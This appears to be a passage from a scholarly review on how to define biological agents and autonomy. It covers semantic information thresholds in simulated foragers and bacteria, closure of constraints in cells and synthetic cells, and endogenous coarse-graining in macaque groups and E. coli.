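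LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) make a similar point with a different framework in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They test controllers that receive an unpredictable challenge of 0 or 1 and must produce a matching response. The signal passes through a sensor, a memory and an actuator, which make errors with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10. A controller that passes the signal on succeeds 78.8% of the time and one that inverts it succeeds 21.2% of the time, although both transmit the same amount of information.

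They also proved that information is necessary for success in such a task. If the controller fails with probability ε, where ε is less than one half, each of the three links must carry at least

1 − h(ε) bits

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the successful controller, this minimum is about 0.25 bits per link, and its links actually carry between 0.53 and 0.71 bits. The proof assumes that the challenge can't be predicted, that no single response works for both challenges, and that there is no other route from challenge to response. A search for agents could therefore use information flow to discard candidates, but would need a measure of success, such as viability, to confirm them.

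LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as part of the observer's description and suggest checking whether results hold for other plausible boundaries. Their experiments with cellular automata show why this is useful. They ran one rule inside a small region and another outside it, flipped single cells, and compared how much of the effect crossed the boundary in each direction. More influence flowed in than out when the region was six cells wide, but slightly more flowed out when it was twenty cells wide. However, widening the region also changed which cells followed which rule, so the experiment altered the system itself as well as its boundary.

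The search could also include the starting distribution. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the one that makes the system's information most valuable, which they describe as the one the system is best fit for. In the food-seeking model, placing the food only at 1 or 5 would make the agent's knowledge about twice as valuable as in the original, because half of the scrambled agents would starve. This method removes one arbitrary choice, but it describes the environment in which the system would benefit most from what it knows, which may not be the environment it lives in.

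### Foragers, bacteria and daisies

Calculating semantic information exactly requires the probabilities of all joint states of system and environment, so it is practical only for small models. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simplified the calculation for a forager that moves across a plane, burns fuel at a constant rate and collects food that appears at random. The forager detects food within a distance R and can collect it within a smaller distance r. When it detects food, it turns and moves toward the food until it has collected it. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

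They scrambled its information by adding noise to the direction in which it turns. If the noise parameter η is 0, the forager heads straight for the food, and if it is 1, the direction is completely random. Each detection then supplies log₂(1/η) bits. They simulated 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 noise levels. Small amounts of noise had almost no effect on lifetime, but beyond a critical level, lifetime fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call this level the semantic threshold, and they derived it from geometry:

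critical η = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

A forager that aims at food at distance R passes within r of it if its angle is off by at most arcsin(r/R). If r is half of R, this angle is 30 degrees, the critical noise level is 1/6 and the threshold is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, the same amount of information as knowing which of six equal sectors the food is in. If r is a tenth of R, the threshold rises to 4.97 bits.

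The threshold stayed the same at other forager speeds, with percentiles of the lifetime distribution in place of expected lifetime, and under three other search strategies, including a random walk. This is good evidence that the threshold does not depend on one particular viability function, although all the functions tested were based on lifetime. The result is less surprising given that, under every strategy, the forager moves straight toward any food it detects, and the formula describes only this movement.

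The formula leaves out the amount of food, but the value of the information depends on it. A forager with a random sensor still runs into some food. At half a critical speed, it lives on average twice as long as its initial fuel would last, and at the critical speed it is effectively immortal. The more food the environment supplies, the lower the critical speed. In a rich enough environment, the forager can therefore do without the 2.58 bits, even though its aim would still become unreliable at the same level of noise.

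*Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bacterium that runs and tumbles on a ten-by-ten grid while a source of nutrients moves around. At each step the bacterium counts the nutrients on its own square and the neighbouring ones, up to a maximum of nine. It tumbles if the count is zero or has fallen, and otherwise keeps going. It dies after 20 steps without food.

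They scrambled the bacterium's information by limiting how high it could count. With a limit of 3, a bacterium can't distinguish 3 nutrients from 4 or more. Each limit therefore coarse-grains the environment, so this method tests the original idea more directly than adding noise does. They ran 20,000 simulations and measured viability as the share of bacteria still alive at step 200. Because small differences in survival were unimportant, they looked for the least information that kept viability within 10% of its original level.

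The limit the bacterium needed depended on the food supply. When the source produced one nutrient per step, a limit of 3 was enough. At two or three nutrients per step, the bacterium needed a limit of 4. Brand and colleagues explain that where nutrients are plentiful, a low limit is reached too easily, and the bacterium can no longer tell whether the concentration is rising. So the same bacterium, with the same rule for movement, needs a finer description of its surroundings in a richer environment.

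The environment clearly selects a grain here, but the exact limits also depend on the 10% tolerance. Limits from 4 to 8 reduced survival only slightly, so a stricter tolerance could require a higher limit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's original definition allows no loss of viability, which would make the result sensitive to tiny differences and simulation noise.

When food was scarcest, the bacterium's viability rose roughly in proportion to the information it acquired. With more food, the curve became S-shaped, and beyond a certain point more information hardly helped.

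*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies the framework to a whole biosphere. Daisy World is a model planet with black daisies, which absorb sunlight and warm it, and white daisies, which reflect sunlight and cool it. As the star brightens, the balance between the two keeps the temperature suitable for both. The new version adds random fluctuations in the star's brightness. Its four variables are the area covered by black daisies, the area covered by white daisies, the temperature and the brightness. There are 14 ways to divide these into an agent and an environment. The paper treats the daisies as the agent because this is the most natural choice under the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life helps to keep its planet habitable. It defines viability as the average share of the habitable land that the daisies cover.

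In their simulations, mutual information between daisies and environment was high on planets with many daisies and low on planets with few. Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 bits and again at about 3.5 bits, though these values depend on how finely they divided the variables into bins. They suggest that a biosphere might need the higher value to get started but only the lower one to survive. Because there are two sharp rises, they call the result only "analogous" to the single threshold in the original theory. They also do not claim to have found a strict semantic threshold, since they left out the scrambling step because the full set of interventions would have taken too much computation.

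The missing step is a serious limitation because low information could be a result of the daisies' death rather than its cause. Once the daisies have died out, the area they cover stays at zero, and a quantity that never varies has no mutual information with anything. Scrambling the daisies' response to temperature while they were still thriving would distinguish these possibilities. Bartlett and colleagues later listed Daisy World among the models with semantic thresholds without mentioning this difference.

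All these applications are simulations. Bartlett and colleagues describe several possible experiments, including one with simple molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor. A light would switch between weak green and strong orange, each of which favours a different type of molecule. Between these periods of growth, the types could convert into one another and return to their usual proportions. If they did so slowly enough, the mixture would still reflect the last colour of light when the next period began. This memory would help the population grow if the colour of one period predicted the next, and the expected gain is proportional to the mutual information between the colours of successive periods.

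## Setting the level by timescale and by the constraints a system maintains

A measure of viability records only how well a system lasts, while the organisational account of life focuses on why it lasts. It treats an organism as a set of constraints that rebuild one another. Everything else that affects the organism, including any constraint it cannot rebuild, belongs to its environment. A constraint stays unchanged over the time taken by the process it constrains, so the account also ties the description of an organism to the timescales of its processes.

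*Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) states the account formally, drawing on two earlier theories. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that an organism makes all its own efficient causes, meaning whatever brings about a change without being the material that changes. Stuart Kauffman described organisms as doing work to build constraints, which then direct energy into further work. Montévil and Mossio found Rosen's theory too abstract to apply, because biologists can't use it to identify which parts of a cell are the efficient causes.

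### Two conditions for a constraint

Suppose a process turns A into B, and let τ be its characteristic time. Montévil and Mossio call C a constraint on this process at timescale τ if two conditions hold:

1. B comes out differently when C acts on the process than when it does not.
2. The aspects of C that make this difference stay the same while the process takes place.

Blood vessels meet both conditions for the transport of oxygen. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their layout does not change in the time blood takes to circulate. Over longer times, new vessels grow and change the layout, which is then itself the product of a process.

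An enzyme has a different role at each of three timescales. Suppose it completes one reaction in a hundredth of a second and lasts 10 hours on average.

| Timescale | What happens to the enzyme | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of a second | It binds the reacting molecule and changes shape | One of the things that change |
| A hundredth of a second | It releases the product and returns to its original shape | A constraint on the reaction |
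| A day | It has a 91% chance of breaking down, and the cell makes new copies | A product |

The second condition coarse-grains C because it applies only to the aspects of C that affect the process. Blood flow, for example, depends on the vessel's tubular shape, not on which particular cells make up its wall. Montévil and Mossio leave the level of description out of their definition because a smooth tube and a collection of cells arranged as a tube constrain the blood in the same way. They accept that some constraints might appear at only one level, but don't think this is generally so. Their account therefore doesn't rank descriptions that include the same constraints, but it does rule out descriptions that are too coarse to include them or that use the wrong timescale.

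The heart seems to break the second condition, because it gives energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which the process uses up. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs this energy and is almost the same after each beat. They treat ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, similarly. ATP is a constraint on the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to a reaction that consumes ATP, because the transfer leaves the cell with the ATP it started with. It is not a constraint on that reaction alone, which uses it up.

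Montévil and Mossio take the timescale from the dynamics of the process being constrained, which answers the suspicion that one can choose a timescale to suit the desired answer. The suspicion comes from examples such as a lump of ice in a stream, which diverts the water and keeps its shape for a second, and so is a constraint over a second. Montévil and Mossio accept that something is a constraint only in relation to a process. The timescale can come, for example, from the constant τ in the expression exp(−t/τ) that describes the process's return to equilibrium after a disturbance. It doesn't depend on how long someone watches. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but the relevant timescale for its enzyme is the time needed to digest a given quantity.

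On this reply, the process fixes the timescale, but the researcher must still choose the process, and Montévil and Mossio acknowledge that different viewpoints are possible. For example, blood takes about a second to pass through a capillary and about a minute to go round the body, and either can be the process of interest. The researcher also has to decide how much change in the constraint C is small enough to ignore. These choices matter little for the ice, because the organisational account requires a system to rebuild its constraints, and nothing in the stream rebuilds the ice.

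### Closure of constraints

One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that makes or repairs the first. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, and on the messenger RNA that specifies the protein's sequence. Both shape the enzyme and remain intact when it is finished. Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed if:

- each constraint depends directly on at least one other in the set;
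- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it;
- the set does not divide into two closed sets.

"Directly" means that the other constraint acts on the last step in producing some relevant aspect of the first. This closure differs from informational closure, which concerns what helps to predict a system's next state.

A much simplified cell, with invented times, gives a loop of three constraints.

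| Constraint | What it does | Time this takes | What renews the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Speeds up the production of membrane lipids | 0.01 seconds | Ribosomes |
| Ribosomes | Build the enzyme | 1 minute | Assembly from parts that the membrane holds together |
| Membrane | Holds the parts of new ribosomes together while they assemble | 10 minutes | Lipids that the enzyme helps to produce |

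Suppose the cell lives in a rock pore that protects its membrane, and that it leaves a crust on the rock that has no effect on the cell. The pore contributes to the loop without depending on it, so it belongs to the environment. So does the crust, which depends on the loop but contributes nothing to it. Montévil and Mossio's diagram also has three constraints in a loop and one outside constraint of each kind. If the cell started to repair the pore, the pore would become part of the system. Closure always holds relative to outside conditions, and a closed system still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings.

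The loop also has no single timescale. The enzyme and the ribosomes each depend on something slower than themselves, but the membrane depends on something much faster. The parts of a loop cannot all depend on slower parts, so a closed system with several timescales must have some parts that depend on slower ones and some that depend on faster ones. This is a problem for the measures of autonomy described earlier, which compare a system with itself one time step later. If the step is 0.01 seconds, the membrane seems permanent, but if it is 10 minutes, the enzyme completes 60,000 reactions between observations. Montévil and Mossio suggest that describing an adult mammal requires timescales from a fraction of a second to a large part of its life.

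A cycle of transformations is not enough for closure. In the water cycle, clouds become rain, which feeds rivers and seas, whose water forms clouds again, but each stage only turns into the next. The constraints on the cycle, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside it.

Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. If every known loop of constraints counted as a system, many fragments of a cell would qualify. Montévil and Mossio therefore attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The boundary then depends on current knowledge, but new discoveries can correct it.

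The same rule could merge organisms that depend on each other into one system. If some members of a human group hunt and others cook, each needs the other's work. Montévil and Mossio argue that at least part of this dependence is indirect, since further processes come between the hunting and the upkeep of anyone's body, so the group doesn't satisfy the strict definition. They accept that symbiotic partners that depend directly on each other form a larger closed system, but maintain that one can still draw boundaries between the partners. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that ecosystems might also be closed.

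### A candle flame, a hurricane and a cell

A candle's wick draws up melted wax and hardly changes over a second, so it is a constraint on the burning. The flame does not make the wick and gradually destroys it, but it does maintain the rising current of hot air that draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane similarly maintains a circulation that brings it heat and moisture.

| System | Supplied from outside | Maintained by the system | Closed? |
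|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Wick and wax | A current of hot air | No |
| Hurricane | Warm sea and cool air above | A circulation of air | No |
| Cell | Nutrients and physical surroundings | Enzymes, ribosomes, membrane and many others | Yes |

Barandiaran uses a definition of self-organisation that fits the first two cases, in which a pattern persists through several constraints and produces at least one of them. Closure also requires each constraint to depend on another in the set.

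The answer for the flame depends on counting only one constraint that it maintains. Someone could instead count the hot zone and the air current separately, say that each maintains the other, and conclude that the flame is closed. One reply draws on Barandiaran's account, in which all the molecules in a simple physical pattern such as Bénard cells contribute in the same way, so there is only one part (the whole pattern) and one function (maintaining it). In a network of chemical reactions, by contrast, differently shaped molecules do different jobs.

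Barandiaran admits that the distinction isn't sharp. Large rotating thunderstorms and the spots that form in some chemical mixtures have distinguishable parts, though both are usually short-lived and adapt very little. Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, but say it is controversial whether self-organising physical systems have some simpler form of self-determination.

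*A Matter of Time*, by López-Díaz and Gershenson, suggests a way to limit the describer's freedom. It treats causal roles as assignments within a model, which can change with the scale and with what one wants to explain. A diagram of dependencies therefore shows only candidate roles, which researchers have to test by intervention. To justify counting two constraints in the flame, they would have to change the air current and the hot zone separately and show that each maintains the other. Researchers still have to propose the candidates, but the experiment can show that a proposal is wrong.

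### A synthetic cell that cannot make its own ribosomes

SpudCell, which a team led by Kate Adamala built from non-living components, has some of the constraints of a cell but not others. The primary report is *A Chemically Defined Synthetic Cell Capable of Growth and Replication* (Gaut et al., 2026). According to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026), SpudCell feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides. Its genome of 90,000 base pairs is spread across seven pieces of DNA.

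Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* reports that SpudCell's genome has no genes for metabolism, so the researchers supply small membrane sacs containing sugar, lipids, enzymes, ribosomes and other molecules. A protein in SpudCell's membrane attracts these sacs and makes them fuse with the cell. Other proteins crowd together on the membrane until it bends and splits, so the cell can divide without an internal skeleton. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* reports that SpudCell makes its fusion and division proteins from its own DNA, using machinery the researchers supply.

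Every organism takes in material from outside, so the supply of sugar and lipids does not by itself count against SpudCell's autonomy. Ribosomes and enzymes are different because they direct processes without being used up, so the researchers who supply them are providing constraints as well as material.

The timescale matters here too. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that the ribosomes supplied to SpudCell, which come from *E. coli*, deteriorate after about five divisions. Over a single division they work much as they would in a bacterium, but over ten divisions SpudCell differs from a bacterium because it cannot replace them.

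SpudCell does contain a small loop, since the fusion protein brings in ribosomes and the ribosomes build more fusion protein. When the researchers changed the genome to produce more of this protein, the altered cells grew faster and outcompeted the originals within five generations. Whether the loop is closed in Montévil and Mossio's sense depends on which aspects of a ribosome count, because their definition requires one constraint to produce "aspects" of another without specifying how many. The fusion protein brings the ribosome into the cell, where it must be to do its job, but the ribosome's structure comes from *E. coli* and nothing in SpudCell maintains it. The loop would therefore be closed on a generous reading of the definition but not on a strict one.

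Other synthetic cells make different constraints. Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, built membrane sacs that copy their own DNA and synthesise membrane lipids, which SpudCell receives from outside. The sacs' synthetic genome encodes only six proteins, far too few to build a ribosome. Listing which constraints each system maintains, and for how long, is more informative than asking whether it is autonomous.

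### Basic autonomy

Under Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno's definition, a system with basic autonomy manages the flow of matter and energy through itself, and thereby controls both its own construction and its exchanges with the environment. To do this, it must "generate and regenerate all the constraints" that define it, including some of its boundary conditions. The definition excludes a system that rebuilds its own constraints but lets its surroundings determine what enters and leaves. Lee and Calvo (2022) quote the definition in full in *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics*.

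Requiring a system to produce all of the constraints that define it is demanding. People, for example, cannot make vitamin B12, which helps certain enzymes work and returns to its original form after each reaction. Humans can still qualify if B12 is not one of their defining constraints, but then someone has to specify which constraints are.

Lee and Calvo apply the definition to robots that grow like roots. One type lengthens by turning a thin plastic tube inside out under pressure, but its tubing comes from a fixed spool and its air or liquid from an external source. EcoBot-II and EcoBot-III use microbes to get energy from biomass, but they too need key materials from outside. For Lee and Calvo, a more autonomous robot would find and process everything it needed to grow. The closure account implies that the robot would also have to rebuild its pump, not only gather its own plastic.

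Enactivists, who see mind as continuous with life, reportedly treat autonomy as all or nothing. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, instead looks for stages leading up to it. The earliest protocells may have been compartments that could make neither lipids nor proteins. Osmosis across their membranes changed their volume, and therefore the concentrations of the molecules inside. In Shirt-Ediss's model, this could produce complex reaction dynamics. The membrane could therefore have constrained the chemistry before any chemistry maintained the membrane and closed the loop.

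### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran requires three things of an agent, which Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009:

- Individuality: there is an identifiable system, which distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment. Jumping meets this condition, but being blown over by the wind does not.
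- Normativity: the activity follows a goal or norm of the system's own. An epileptic seizure comes from within a person but is not an action.

Barandiaran illustrates them with the model protocell mentioned earlier, which runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Here F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that joins the membrane. Adding up the reactions gives F → A + M + W, so each molecule of food yields one membrane molecule, one waste molecule and one more A to keep the cycle going.

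Whether this protocell is closed depends on the timescale. The individual reactions use up A, B and C, so these molecules are not constraints on those reactions. But over a full round, the cycle regenerates the A it started with and produces one more, so it acts like a catalyst that turns food into membrane. Montévil and Mossio's treatment of ATP supports counting the cycle as a constraint at this longer timescale. The cycle then renews the membrane, which holds the cycle's molecules together.

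The protocell's norms come from the same loop. The cycle must produce M fast enough to replace membrane molecules as they decay. Food must enter slowly enough that the protocell doesn't burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle running. A membrane that keeps intake between these limits makes the protocell a candidate for agency, though Barandiaran regards a cell that swims toward nutrients as a clearer case. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions similarly, as causal relations subject to closure. On this view, limiting intake is a function of the membrane because it helps maintain the organisation that maintains the membrane. A thermostat also stays close to a preferred state, but its user chooses that state.

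Asymmetry is harder to establish. Barandiaran points out that a whisper carrying about 10⁻⁹ joules can send millions of people to another country, whereas moving them by external force would take at least 10⁹ joules. This shows that the energy for the movement did not come from the whisper. But a spark can also release far more energy than it carries when it sets fire to a forest. What distinguishes the travellers is that their own organisation stores the energy and directs its release. (Abel and colleagues argue that judging conditions like these depends on a frame of reference.)

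### Emergence and the choice of level

Barandiaran distinguishes structural from organisational emergence. In structural emergence, parts of a given type under given conditions produce a pattern that follows a general law, as in crystals, traffic jams and flocks of birds. In organisational emergence, different parts contribute in different ways to keeping one particular individual in existence.

Barandiaran uses sifting flour to show why the higher level matters for explanation. If we shake a sieve for long enough, every particle smaller than the holes will pass through, so we can predict the result from the size of the holes without following the particles. The sieve is a constraint in Montévil and Mossio's sense because it changes where the flour goes while keeping its own shape. It also coarse-grains the flour into particles that fit through the holes and particles that do not. Finer holes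 would group the same flour differently. A cell's membrane sorts molecules similarly, but the cell has to keep making the membrane.

Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, claim that arrangements of related parts have irreducible properties and distinctive causal powers. Barandiaran accepts that an organisation is nothing more than all its constituents and their relationships, but denies that averages or the properties of individual parts can explain it. This weaker claim is enough to justify describing a cell by its constraints, and it avoids the objection from Ohmura and colleagues that nobody can change a macrostate without changing the microstate.

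### Anticipation as a further condition

*A Matter of Time* classifies the 2009 definition among those that identify agency with robust goal-directedness or self-stabilisation, and objects that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also show stable or recurrent behaviour. The objection is not quite fair, because the definition's individuality and normativity conditions are meant to exclude a thermostat whose boundary and target come from its maker. The paper also argues that the wider tradition of biological autonomy risks treating agency as a basic feature of life without explaining how it could develop gradually from simpler matter.

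López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a formal model of a cell that fabricates its components and assembles them into working parts. Deleting particular relations from the model produces simpler organisations, which they order by the relations that remain. They stress that this is not an evolutionary ladder. They add time to the model because constraints act, decay and return at different rates, so a diagram without time cannot show how the system keeps going. They then separate four conditions:

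| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates its own constitutive constraints while exchanging matter with its surroundings |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to maintain the conditions for its own viability |
| Agency | Adjusts its coupling with the environment in anticipation of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Reconstructs the variables, responses and norms that define its future viability |

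The third condition separates agency from self-maintenance more clearly than the 2009 definition does, but it can be hard to apply because whether a system anticipates depends on which event is considered. Suppose one protocell closes its pores when it begins to swell, and another closes them when the water outside becomes less salty, which usually leads to swelling. Only the second acts before swelling, but both act before bursting, since slight swelling is an early sign of it. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a provisional set of measurable signatures, including one for anticipation, and anyone using such a test would need to specify the event and its timescale in advance.

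## Coarse-grainings that a system makes for itself

In internal coarse-graining, a system's own mechanisms compress detail, and what the system does next depends on the result. For example, a protocell that closes its pores when the water outside becomes less salty is responding to a coarse-graining, because saltiness depends on how many ions reach the membrane and not on which ones. The protocell does this grouping itself, without an outside observer.

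Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, uses the term endogenous coarse-graining for coarse-graining that a system does for itself, and suggests that it occurs in many adaptive systems. The system's components, such as the animals in a group, estimate regularities in their surroundings and adjust their behaviour to the estimates. A coarse variable can then affect the behaviour it summarises. Flack sees two advantages. An animal that keeps a summary can forget the events behind it, and a summary of many noisy events usually predicts the future better than any one of them.

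### Power in a macaque group

Flack's main case is a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in the US state of Georgia. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) reviews the data, which come from 156 hours of observing the group's 48 socially mature members over 20 weeks.

Each macaque summarises its own fights. Who wins a fight depends on stable factors such as body size and experience, and on passing ones such as fatigue and which allies are nearby. A macaque that has lost to another often enough begins to bare its teeth silently at the winner when they meet peacefully. Flack interprets this as a signal that the sender accepts the subordinate role and will yield in future conflicts.

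The group's signals in turn determine each macaque's power, which Flack defines as the degree of consensus that the macaque can win fights. Multiplying the number of signals a macaque receives by the number of different senders gives a good approximation of its power. Twelve signals give a score of 72 if they come from six senders, but only 24 if they come from two. Flack's analyses suggest that macaques can roughly estimate their own power and how it compares with others'.

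| | Fights | Peaceful signals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs observed | 761 | 704 |
| Changes of outcome or direction | 292 | 2 |
| Changes per pair | 0.384 | 0.003 |

A signal is a much steadier guide to a relationship than the last fight. Flack says signals change about 165 times more slowly than fight outcomes, although the counts in the table give about 135. Both figures depend on only two signal reversals, and a third would have lowered the table's ratio to about 90. The choice of period also favours slow signals, because Flack analysed months in which the group was stable and defined stability as the absence of signal reversals that changed anyone's power score.

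The summaries affect later behaviour. Pairs that have exchanged signals fight less and spend more time together. The most powerful macaques can break up other animals' fights at almost no risk to themselves, because no other macaque challenges them. When researchers stopped these animals from intervening, social interactions became riskier, the macaques put less effort into alliances and the group became more cliquish.

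This experiment is good evidence that policing holds the group together, but weaker evidence that macaques act on estimates of power, because the researchers blocked the interventions without changing any animal's estimates. Flack also lacked the data to measure how quickly power itself changes. *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State* treats power as constant over the study period to study its effect on the animals' strategies without considering feedback. The macaque data therefore support each half of the loop better than they support the whole loop running over time.

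### When an estimate becomes a cause

Downward causation is the idea that a higher level of organisation can affect the parts that make it up. Flack distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In apparent downward causation, at least some components adjust their behaviour to an estimate of an aggregate property, even if the estimate is poor. It becomes effective downward causation when:

- the aggregate property changes slowly and predicts the system's future;
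- small disturbances do not alter it;
- nearly all the components use estimates of it, and their estimates largely agree;
- the mutual information between the aggregate property and the components' behaviour rises as the estimates converge.

The components can still disagree about what to do. Two macaques might agree on which animal is powerful, but one may seek its company and the other avoid it.

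Flack also proposes a rise over time in I(M;X|E) as a sign that a new level of organisation is forming, where M is the aggregate variable, X the components' behaviour and E the environment. Suppose that two rivals are equally likely to be the stronger, three macaques independently judge which one is, and M is the majority's verdict. If each judge is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time and I(M;X|E) is 0.18 bits. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time and I(M;X|E) rises to 0.94 bits. The value can therefore rise just because the judges are getting worse, which is why Flack's separate requirement that the estimates be good enough for prediction is needed.

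Philosophers have a more general objection to downward causation in which a whole affects the very parts that realise it. *How causal is “circular causality”?* separates this disputed kind from ordinary cases, such as a stone breaking a window, where a large object disturbs the molecules of something else. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, quote Jaegwon Kim's challenge that if the parts fix the state of the whole, they seem able to cause everything the whole is supposed to cause.

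Flack replies that the components themselves cause the effects, by responding to patterns they perceive. This reply succeeds where a component's estimate of a pattern is a physical state separate from what it summarises. For example, one could in principle make a macaque misjudge a rival without altering its past fights, and then observe whether it behaved differently. The reply fails for an electroencephalogram, which coarse-grains the activity of many neurons. The objection from Ohmura and colleagues applies there, because nobody can change the pattern without changing the neurons.

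On this reading, however, the cause is the macaque's estimate of power, and power itself matters only to the extent that the estimates reflect it. Flack accepts that components can tune to a slow variable that summarises the facts badly, and expects the system to eventually fail when this happens.

### Compression and constraint in a single cell

Horibe and Suzuki look for the same kind of loop within a single system. In their account, internal coarse-graining compresses the system's microstate X into a macroscopic variable of the system's own, which then constrains how X changes.

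In bacterial chemotaxis, the receptors in the cell's membrane can be in a vast number of joint states, but the signal that reaches the motors is the level of phosphorylated CheY, which affects which way they turn. This level is a coarse-graining of the receptor states, and it is a physical quantity that the cell produces and uses. "Run or tumble" is also a coarse-graining, in this case of the motors' states, but a researcher can define it even if nothing in the cell computes it.

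Horibe and Suzuki also cite "fragments", a term from models of cell signalling. Suppose a protein has ten sites that can each carry a phosphate group, and no reaction depends on more than one site. The protein has 1,024 possible versions, but the reactions depend only on the proportion of proteins with a phosphate group at each site. So the cell's own interactions determine which distinctions matter. Flack also discusses fragments, but more cautiously, because the work on them did not explain how a cell produces them and might have no bearing on downward causation.

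Horibe and Suzuki use "downward causation" in a weak sense. The macroscopic variable restricts what the parts can do without adding a new force or breaking any microscopic law. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* defines it similarly, with higher levels constraining lower ones by setting many of their initial and boundary conditions.

The restriction can be structural, as when a protocell's membrane confines the reactions inside it, or dynamical, making some future changes more likely than others. Horibe and Suzuki count the glider in the Game of Life as a structural case, because it determines which neighbours each grid cell meets without altering the rule.

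Ohmura and colleagues argue that a cause must come before its effect and influence it through some mechanism, so being a constraint or a boundary condition is not enough. By this standard, even the weak sense of downward causation covers two different relationships. The CheY level qualifies as a cause because it changes first and its molecules then bind to the motors. The glider does not qualify, because it consists of the same grid cells that it is supposed to constrain and so cannot change before they do.

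*How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems* does not count any pattern imposed from outside, such as a gradient in the environment, as a source of downward causation. By this rule, a sugar gradient that steers a bacterium is an ordinary outside influence, whereas the cell's CheY level can be part of a loop of downward causation.

### Warming as a sign of oxygen loss

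A bacterium can also use such a variable to prepare for a future event. *E. coli* warms up as soon as it enters a mammal's mouth and loses oxygen later, as it moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested whether the cells treat warming as a sign of the coming loss of oxygen.

Bacteria warmed from 25°C to 37°C turned down their genes for aerobic respiration even though oxygen remained plentiful. Across the genome, their response to warming had a correlation of 0.39 with their response to losing oxygen. The responses to ultraviolet light and osmotic stress had correlations of only −0.06 and 0.11 with the response to losing oxygen, so the response to warming was not a general reaction to stress.

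The link also works in reverse, since a drop in oxygen activated genes that protect against heat, even though warming comes first on the way into the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the cells also use events that occur together to recognise where they are. This would be a coarse-graining of the environment in which warmth and lack of oxygen both count as signs of being inside a host.

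To find out whether some biochemical necessity ties the two responses together, they reversed the natural pattern. In the new environment, oxygen rose from 0 to 21% about 40 minutes after the temperature went up, and fell about 40 minutes after it went down. Turning down respiration on warming was now a costly mistake. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than half, and the link weakened:

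| Time after warming | Correlation in original strain | Correlation in evolved strain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 44 minutes | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The result rules out a fixed biochemical link. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the link might have evolved in response to some pattern in the wild other than the journey into the gut. Horibe and Suzuki take the link's quick weakening as evidence that the constraint belongs to the bacterium's own organisation rather than following from physical law. But the population changed by selection over generations, so the experiment does not show a single cell revising what it anticipates.

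It is also unclear how common such anticipation is. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* identifies only two earlier studies that reported it in this species. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* compared 203 pairs of growth conditions in another bacterium, *S. oneidensis*, and found two statistically significant cases. In the stronger one, cells growing on amino acids activated genes that they would need to grow on gelatin. According to the paper, the bacterium probably cannot tell the two foods apart, in which case what looks like foresight would be the result of grouping them too coarsely.

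### The internal and external gaps

Horibe and Suzuki use two gaps to describe agency. One, the internal gap, is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs. In the reversed environment, the original strain of *E. coli* had a large internal gap every time it warmed up, because it prepared for a loss of oxygen just before oxygen arrived.

They treat this gap as an error signal that can trigger a correction, as when a bacterium turns away from food that has reached a harmful concentration.

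Correction can fail in two ways. The system may anticipate appropriately but be unable to make the adjustments, which Horibe and Suzuki illustrate with chronic fatigue syndrome. Or it may keep anticipating the wrong thing despite repeated mismatches, as in anxiety disorders. They count the system as an agent in both cases because it is still trying to regulate itself, unlike a rolling stone, which anticipates nothing and so cannot fail in these ways.

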